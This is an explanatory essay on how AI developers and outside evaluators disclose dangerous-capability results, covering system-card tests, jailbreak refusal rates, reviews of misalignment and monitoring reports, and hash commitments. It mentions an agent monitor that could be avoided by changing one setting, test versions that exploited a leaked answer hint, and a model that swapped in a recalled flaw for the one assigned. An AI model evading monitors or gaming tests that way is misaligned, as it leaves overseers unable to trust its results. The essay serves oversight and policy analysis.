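The last column counts refusals as correct because Astra refuses some of the questions, which makes it look less capable than it is. On the tacit knowledge test, this adjustment determines whether Astra exceeds the warning score. Its raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, and the adjustment raises it to 54, so Astra refused about 16 questions. It got about 86% of the other 44 or so right, which is still above the warning score. OpenAI doesn't report the 86% figure, but readers can calculate it because the card includes both scores and the number of questions.

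The numbers of experts also help readers judge how reliable the warning score is. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the two or three best performers, so one unusually strong or weak recruit could shift the warning score of 36.4% by several points. That probably doesn't matter for Astra, whose adjusted score was 63.5%, but it would for a model that scored 38%.

Astra exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests after adjustment. OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative and is considering retiring them. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High, and it said laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion.

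For the higher Critical level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI tested Astra on harmless stand-in tasks. For example, it asked Astra to predict how well modified shells of a virus used in gene therapy would package genetic material, or which mutations would appear as viruses that infect bacteria evolved. In another test, Astra had to rank how well the spike proteins of three bat coronaviruses helped viruses enter cells carrying receptors from 35 mammals, which the laboratory had measured using viruses that could not reproduce. OpenAI could describe these tasks in detail because they are fairly safe.

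Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. On the coronavirus test, for instance, its best score was 0.45 and the threshold was 0.75. OpenAI acknowledges that setting the thresholds for the three new tests was difficult, and says it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It doesn't report how much the experts disagreed, although an attacker would gain nothing from knowing that. A score of 0.45 is reassuring if nearly all of them suggested about 0.75, but much less so if their answers ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

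A test that OpenAI was retiring shows why readers should want to know how a developer ran its tests. The model had to identify which of five designed proteins bound to a target, and was not supposed to know that only one did. OpenAI found that some interim versions of Astra had worked this out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". Such a leak would tend to raise scores, yet Astra scored 0.0%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6%, so another factor must also have affected the score. OpenAI reported both the odd result and the flaw, although it could have dropped the test without comment.

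OpenAI was more guarded about what it thinks an attacker would do. It based its safeguards partly on three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker, but showed the details only to selected outsiders because they "may pose information hazards". This is a good reason, since a realistic plan for a biological attack is about the clearest example of something a developer should not publish. But without the details, the public can't judge whether OpenAI prepared for the right threats.

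Outside testers gave readers another way to check the safeguards. In OpenAI's evaluation of severe biological requests, Astra's responses scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse. The two evaluations used different requests and scoring rules, and a response can be safe without being a refusal. Still, a reader who saw only OpenAI's score would have been too confident in the safeguards.

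SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the next model before its system card appeared. SecureBio got access on 26 October, three weeks before the release, and tested an early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. The model itself rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them all along, so the filters had masked a weakness in the model's own training. SecureBio named the kind of request and the result, but left out anything that would help someone evade screening.

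### What OpenAI disclosed about hacking

OpenAI was more definite about hacking, stating that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". It also pointed out that some of the benchmark scores are less impressive than they look. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but it may have seen many of those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

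The strongest evidence came from attacks on real products in a laboratory. OpenAI gave Astra a browser's source code and ordinary research tools, and told it the goal. Experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that this build of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took less than 12 hours to write an exploit that gave it greater privileges on a hardened operating system.

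OpenAI told the maintainers about the flaws but withheld the products' names, their configurations and details of how the exploits worked "to reduce risk to systems that may remain unpatched". Both are ordinary practice in computer security. Readers lose little from the omissions, since they can judge the model's strength without knowing which browser it exploited.

They lose more from not knowing how often such attempts fail. OpenAI wrote that its experts had supervised "several" of these evaluations, on targets "including" a browser and an operating system kernel, but it described only two, both successes. If Astra broke two targets out of ten, that is very different from two out of two, and publishing the total would not make the maintainers of the other eight less safe.

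The testing firm Irregular ran separate tests and reported failures as well as successes. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware (38%), against 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the browser and the operating system. OpenAI may have given the model more time and more helper agents than Irregular did, or the two may have meant different things by "hardened". It would help to know which, because the definition of the Critical threshold uses the same word.

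OpenAI also measured how much its safeguards restrict the model. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit proving that a flaw is real. For users in Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, the figure was 92%. FAR.AI had recommended this sort of comparison. It shows that the low figure comes from the safeguards, not from weakness in the model. A criminal could also learn from it that a Daybreak Blue account is worth stealing. OpenAI requires individual members of the programme to turn on extra account security.

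### Whether developers reveal more about biology or hacking

OpenAI reported expert scores alongside its biology results, but most of the tests are questions about laboratory work or proxies for more dangerous tasks. In cyber, it reported working attacks on real products, but it is hard to tell how a skilled human would have done.

Comparing a model with human experts is easier in biology than in cybersecurity. A developer can pay 12 scientists to answer 156 questions. To get a comparable figure for the browser attack, it would have to find several of the world's better exploit developers, give each the same unfamiliar code and wait, perhaps for months. Anthropic partly solved this problem for Mythos Preview by reporting how long experts would need for some tasks.

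Developers also describe attackers more openly in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI listed its cyber scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences. Anyone who follows the news could have written this list. OpenAI could presumably have described the biological scenarios just as vaguely, for example by saying whether the imagined attacker was a lone amateur or a trained group, without naming a pathogen.

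OpenAI can also name the browser once its users have installed the patch, but it has no obvious time to publish the biological scenarios. The public may never see them, so independent reviewers matter more in biology.

There may also be a commercial reason for the difference. A developer that sells security tools benefits from a story about a model breaking a browser in 41 hours, but a similar story about a virus probably wouldn't attract customers.

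### Which omissions protect the public

A plausible rule of thumb is that leaving out a task description may protect the public, but leaving out a sample size, a human baseline or an error rate usually protects only the developer. Recent system cards mostly fit this rule, with some important exceptions.

The rule works best for sample sizes. In another test, Astra broke 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. If the 22 were a random sample of such software, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%. If OpenAI had written only "45.5%", readers might have thought the measurement was much more precise. OpenAI published the counts, which seem unlikely to help attackers, but withheld the names of the software because all but one of the flaws were still unknown to the public.

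OpenAI was less forthcoming about its search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It reported that one part of this work used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. It also wrote that its searches had "identified additional jailbreaks" that produced help with exploits, and that it had implemented mitigations, but it did not say how many jailbreaks it had found. Attackers would learn very little more from a count, since they already know from OpenAI's statement that jailbreaks exist, but a count would help readers judge how many others are probably left.

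A developer may omit a human baseline because the comparison would be embarrassing or because nobody has measured one. Readers can't tell which unless the developer says so, which takes little effort.

Error rates can be an exception when they describe safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra, without its outer layers of protection, on prompts that attacking models had written to get past earlier versions. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts about severe biological harm but only 91.5% of the cyber prompts. An attacker can learn from these figures that Astra's refusals are weaker for cyber prompts. If each cyber prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of at least one success.

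Even so, OpenAI was probably right to publish those figures. Ordinary users also face filters and bans, so an attacker can't assume the 8.5% applies to them. Anyone determined enough could also estimate the rate by trying. A table of which topics each filter tends to miss would be much more dangerous. OpenAI says the card contains only a summary of its internal safeguards report, which has further details that might be useful to attackers. OpenAI could reasonably leave a table like that in the internal report.

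Task descriptions don't fit the rule perfectly either. Developers sometimes keep harmless questions private to stop models from learning the answers, as with the unpublished laboratory protocols. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows what can happen to a public test. But readers can't check whether private questions are realistic or too easy. In a few cases, the secrecy may mainly protect a supplier's data.

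Outsiders can check some of this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can interpret reported results more accurately if they know the developer's methods, such as whether it tested a specially trained version of the model. With stable access to the same model, they can also repeat the tests, which makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details about safety filters could help adversaries if they leaked. The number of experts in a baseline study or targets in a hacking test carries no such risk, so developers don't need to restrict it to vetted reviewers.

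### Comparing one card with the next

Readers often want to know whether a model is more dangerous than the one before it. This can be hard to judge if the developer changes the tests or thresholds between system cards, which it sometimes has good reasons to do.

OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological capability with three new ones. It reported the old results one last time and explained what was wrong with the tests, so at least one model has scores on both sets. It also expects to change the new thresholds as it learns more. Anthropic's change is easier to miss. The contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an "updated threshold for development of novel biological and chemical weapons". An older card and a newer one may therefore be using different thresholds when both report that a model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons.

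A public log of changes saves readers who downloaded an earlier version of a system card from having to compare the two line by line. According to the log for the Astra card, OpenAI corrected health scores on 22 September because a faulty test setup had affected them. Two weeks earlier, it had removed a chart "to reduce confusion" and added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model reliable.

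Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem in developers' safety frameworks, where some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. They also found that every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Even when a system card reports a precise score, the developer must still use its own judgement to decide whether that score crosses a threshold worded this way.

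### "We cannot rule out"

Developers often describe a threshold without saying whether the model has crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote of its next flagship model that it had "decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High capability".

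Nobody can ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot could release a pathogen, so a developer has to infer the answer from troubleshooting questions and limited trials. If the results are ambiguous, "we cannot rule it out" describes the evidence more honestly than a yes or a no.

But the phrase covers a wide range of probabilities. One developer might use it whenever it thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and another only when it thinks the chance is 50%. Readers couldn't tell which was meant. A developer could fix this by publishing a rough probability, or by describing a result that would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

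The phrase also becomes less informative each time a developer uses it. OpenAI put ChatGPT Agent in the High category for biology in July 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same category in November 2026. The models improved a great deal in those 16 months, but the label stayed the same, so readers can see the improvement only from the scores.

OpenAI's statement about Astra in August was closer to a warning. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability. The company said it wanted to be transparent with the public and with safety and security researchers. It published so quickly that it could hardly have had full results ready. In a later post, before the release, OpenAI described how it was assessing the model and promised more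 in the system card.

Defenders could act on this warning even without the details. A company that had been putting off software updates had a new reason to install them before Astra came out. Attackers learned that a stronger model was coming, but they couldn't use it yet, and OpenAI had not told them how to attack anything. Rivals probably gained the most, for the same reasons as with Mythos Preview.

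The August statement is hard to call evasive, because OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra and within a month gave a definite answer backed by evidence. The GPT-5.3-Codex card is more open to that criticism, because OpenAI assumed the worst about hacking but not about long-range autonomy. When a developer says it can't rule out a dangerous capability, readers can check whether it accepts the restrictions that would apply if the model had that capability. They can also check whether it applies the same standard to the next uncertain result, even if doing so would delay a product.

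## Ways to share findings without publishing everything

Readers of a system card usually can't see what the developer left out. To reduce this problem, a developer can show the missing material to someone the public has reason to trust, or publish a short code now that lets people check a document it releases later. Anthropic did both in 2026. Some of the other arrangements below are still proposals.

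### A reviewer who has read the full report

In August 2026 Anthropic wrote a full risk report and published a redacted version. It gave the full text to METR, an evaluation group, which reviewed the section on misalignment. Anthropic read the review before METR published it on 20 October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

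Their most useful finding came from examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers did not see the examples, which might have shown someone how to evade the monitoring, but they did learn that the public version made the monitoring look too strong, which they could not have discovered from that version alone.

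The review also helps readers decide which parts of the report to rely on. Anthropic built the section from eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If the low risk depends mainly on limited capabilities, it may not stay low for long, because the models are improving quickly.

Readers have to trust METR's judgement. They also have to trust that Anthropic put the important facts in the full report, since the reviewers worked from that document alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. But the public might never hear of a vetoed review, so the published reviews done on these terms could look better than the complete set.

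Anthropic had given METR unredacted material before, including a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that METR (2026) reviewed in March. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR, which had also run its own tests of the model, agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It published reviews of both the original report and a revised version, so readers could see what was wrong with the first one.

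Two later assessments, both from 5 November, show how much a reviewer may have to leave out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

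METR was allowed to tell readers this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without giving away the secret. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers got METR's interpretation and could not use the evidence to form their own.

Anthropic announced better terms for reviewers on 15 October. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, office space and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This fixes the worst problem with the October review, though a developer without a veto can still remove a lot through redactions.

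Reviewers can also leak what they see. In their January paper on access for evaluators, Charnock and colleagues warned that someone who works with several developers could inadvertently carry one company's methods to another. A malicious evaluator could use a version of a model without refusals to plan a cyberattack. The researchers consider such leaks unlikely and suggest ordinary precautions such as temporary accounts and records of which files people open.

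### A third party that decides what to acknowledge

METR reviewed a report that Anthropic had already decided to publish in some form. Ryan Greenblatt proposes that developers report dangerous capabilities to a third party, which would decide whether to tell the public at all, because developers have a conflict of interest.

Greenblatt proposed this in a footnote and did not design the institution, so others would have to settle important details. The third party could be a government office, a nonprofit or a panel of specialists. It would need enough expertise to question the developer's account, and the right to publish even if the developer objected, because otherwise it could only give advice.

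The third party has no product to sell, but it may have other reasons to stay silent. People will blame it if it announces a capability and an attack follows, but few will ever connect its silence to a health agency's failure to prepare. An organisation that depends on press attention or donations might instead favour announcing.

A decision to stay silent also creates a deep secret, in Pozen's sense, because the public doesn't know there is anything to ask about. One remedy would be to make each decision expire after, say, six months. The third party would then have to publish the finding or renew the secrecy, and once a year it would publish the number of renewals across all developers. A legislator who read that the third party was withholding three findings could ask for a confidential briefing. Rivals and attackers would learn that the findings existed, but not what they were or which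 developers had made them.

The arrangement fails if the developer doesn't report its findings. A voluntary scheme is especially fragile because a developer that dislikes one decision can withhold its next finding.

### Four levels of publication

Whoever makes the decision can choose something between silence and full publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of publication for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. At every level, the developer sees the full findings.

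1. The public hears nothing, not even that the assessment took place. Attackers gain nothing and developers are most willing to take part, but they face no public pressure to fix what the evaluators find.
2. The evaluators name the developer and give the purpose and dates of the assessment. This tells the public that someone has looked, which people may mistake for a clean bill of health.
3. The evaluators publish a summary of their findings and recommendations, along with what access they had and how uncertain they are. Readers can see what the evaluators concluded but can't check the evidence. The evaluators may also come under pressure to leave out a near miss because nobody was hurt.
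4. The evaluators publish a detailed report with their methods, evidence and unresolved questions. Outsiders can then challenge the reasoning, but the evaluators run a greater risk of exposing a weakness or a trade secret.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would say whether any redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would also publish which recommendations it planned to follow.

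To persuade reluctant developers to take part, an agreement could include an exit clause that lets them block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. If a developer uses the clause, a report at the third or fourth level becomes a bare statement at the second.

Readers could still draw a conclusion from a blocked report if they knew about the clause. Suppose that two of ten assessments have bad findings. The developer blocks both reports, and also blocks one of the eight good ones because it contains real secrets. Two of the three blocked reports have bad findings, so a reader who sees only a bare statement should put the chance of bad findings at about 67%, up from 20%. If developers often blocked good reports too, readers could infer much less from a blocked report.

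Evaluators have already tried this kind of access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents its own staff use. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could avoid it by changing one setting. The evaluator also found a bug that left some calls between agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. A private report was enough to get the bug fixed, but publication let outsiders know that the monitoring had been weaker than it looked.

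METR and Redwood Research had a harder time investigating the Hugging Face intrusion at OpenAI. They planned two days on site and spent six. They could not query the model involved and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The evaluators still published a detailed account, which covered the limits on their access and the significance of the redactions.

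Readers of a long report may still be unable to tell what was left out, though. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of the four had to approve the text. But METR removed some of the supporting context without marking every omission. The shorter review of Anthropic's risk report was more open about its omissions.

Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone with authority will act. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to a government. They concede that developers may be less willing to volunteer for evaluation if evaluators can go to the government. Laws can reduce the need for volunteers. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large developers to have a third party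 audit their compliance with the law every year.

### Publishing a fingerprint first

A developer can also publish a document's hash before releasing the document itself. The hash is a short string computed from the document, so anyone can recompute it after the release to check that the document hasn't changed.

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. It turns "Hello" with a capital H into one that begins 185f8db3. Even a tiny edit to a document produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that produces the same string as the first.

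Suppose a developer writes "Our model can break into program X" on 1 March and publishes only the sentence's hash. The program's maintainer fixes the flaw, and the developer publishes the sentence itself on 1 September. If its hash matches the one published in March, the developer must have had that exact sentence by then.

A short sentence like this one needs extra protection, because an attacker who guessed the wording could try the names of 10,000 popular programs in under a second and see which one produced the same hash. The developer should therefore add a long random string to the document before hashing it, and reveal the string along with the document.

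A developer could also cheat by committing to two documents, one reporting that a model is dangerous and the other that it is safe, and later releasing whichever is more convenient. Readers can catch this only if they have a complete list of the developer's commitments, including the ones it never opened.

After publishing its first few hashes for Mythos Preview's findings in April, Anthropic built a public ledger, which covers other Claude models as well. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, each a hash of one finding's details. Anthropic reveals more about a finding as it moves through the process:

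| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | Hash and commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the software project, type of flaw and identifier |

If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, the hash stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. This makes it harder to commit to several versions and quietly drop the embarrassing ones. The dates are less reliable because Anthropic takes them from its own records, and it notes that a commitment date can be earlier than the date when it computed or first listed the hash. To prove that Anthropic had a document on a given day, a sceptic would need an independent copy of the ledger from that day.

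Readers can't tell from a hash whether the document is true or important. The document could describe a trivial bug, or a serious one that the model hallucinated. A hash also doesn't force the developer to release the document. Anthropic has promised to do so, but if it broke that promise, readers would have only the hash and couldn't learn from it what the document said.

The statistics published with the ledger are more informative than the hashes. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' reports and confirmed 94.2% of them. This partly supplies the false-alarm rate that critics had asked for in April, but the firms had reviewed only about 17% of the 37,966 candidate flaws, and the figure combines several models. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without this outside review. Altogether it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%.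 An attacker can learn from these numbers that many flaws remain open, but not where to find them.

Hashes could also make redacted risk reports easier to check. A developer could publish the hash of the full report on the day it released the redacted version. California requires developers to keep the originals, so if an accident led to an investigation, officials there could demand the full report and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since. The hash would reveal none of the redacted text to attackers, and publishing it would take minutes.

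### Different rules for different flaws

Outside evaluators have to decide how long to wait before publishing their own findings. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce distinguishes two kinds of flaw in AI systems.

A security vulnerability has a clear definition and a feasible technical fix, and malicious people could soon use it to do concrete harm. Transluce counts a few of the most severe safeguard failures as vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak that works on almost any request. It generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days if the system is publicly available. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

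For behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception and manipulation, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot encourages delusions, for instance, users can switch to another product as soon as they know, and criminals gain little from the news.

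The distinction is sensible, but a dangerous capability fits neither category well. A model that can help make a pathogen may be working exactly as its developer intended, so there may be nothing to patch. Outsiders could also misuse news of this capability much more easily than news about flattery. Transluce would probably rely on its exception for information hazards, which lets it withhold details that would mainly help malicious people. It specifically mentions open-weight models, since nobody can patch copies people have already downloaded.

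Confidentiality agreements could be a more important exception in practice. Transluce may sign one to get privileged access, and the agreement may override the 60-day rule. Evaluators with privileged access may therefore have less freedom to publish what they find than those without it.

### Independent assessors and a fusion centre

The Federation of American Scientists wants to add outside checks to the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

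The proposal would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. An assessor would examine a model, and government agencies would still make the final decision. Separately, NIST, the US standards institute, would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner with early access to strong models.

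These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, which is an advantage over a firm that hopes for repeat business. They are less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and they already work with the agencies whose judgements they would check. They might catch a technical error but be slow to accuse an agency of favouritism. Publishing the partner criteria would help outsiders more, because a company that officials turned down could see which requirement it had failed.

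Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre, a place where government and industry would pool what they know. Developers know what their models can do, while much of what intelligence agencies know about how hostile groups seek such capabilities is classified. Cybersecurity already has channels for sharing some of this information. Biology has no established equivalent between government and industry, which worries Hersman because models may soon cross the higher biological thresholds. (Hersman uses the name "Mythos 5" for the model that Anthropic withheld in the spring, which was Mythos Preview.)

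The suspension of Fable 5 in June is Hersman's main example of what goes wrong without such a centre. Anthropic described the problem as a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the company and the government made up the rules as they went along. With a fusion centre, they could at least have examined the same evidence before the government acted.

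A centre like this would probably lead to better decisions, but it wouldn't let the public judge them. It would also hold both developers' most worrying findings and secret intelligence about attackers, which would make it an attractive target for spies. An annual public report could provide some accountability, for example by listing how many warnings the centre received and how quickly its members acted on them.

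### Comparing the arrangements

The ratings in this table are judgements, and they assume that each arrangement works roughly as its designers intend.

| Arrangement | Help to attackers | Independence | Public consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the full report | Little, unless the reviewer leaks | Good if the developer has no veto | Readers learn whether redactions mislead them |
| Third party decides | None if it stays silent | Good if it can overrule the developer | None if it stays silent |
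| Statement that a review occurred | Almost none | Hard to judge from outside | Very little |
| Detailed report | Some, if redactions miss something | Good if evaluators control the text | Critics can challenge the evidence |
| Hash of a document | Almost none | Anyone can check it, but the developer controls release | None until release |
| Federally funded assessors | Little | Good towards developers, weaker towards government | Little, since results stay classified |
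| Published partner criteria | Very little | Government writes and applies them | Rejected companies can object |
| Fusion centre | None unless someone breaches it | Weak, since developers and officials take part | None unless it publishes |
| Transluce's rules | Some, if a flaw is still open after 60 days | Good, except under confidentiality agreements | Users can avoid a flawed product |

No single arrangement does well in every column, but several combine easily. Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model could guide a small team through making a pathogen. It could publish a hash of the full finding that day, among its routine hashes, and send the document to a reviewer and the government. Officials could then warn the companies that sell DNA. In a public summary at the end of the quarter, the reviewer could say that the developer had found a serious biological capability and whether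 its response was adequate, without naming the pathogen or the method. If even the summary seemed too dangerous, a third party could delay it for six months.

The developer could prevent all of this by never writing the finding down or sending it to anyone. Evaluators who work inside the company all year have some chance of discovering it, particularly if they can read internal messages and question staff. Charnock and colleagues also want the agreements to preserve evaluators' legal rights as whistleblowers, so that they can go to the authorities if the developer ignores them.
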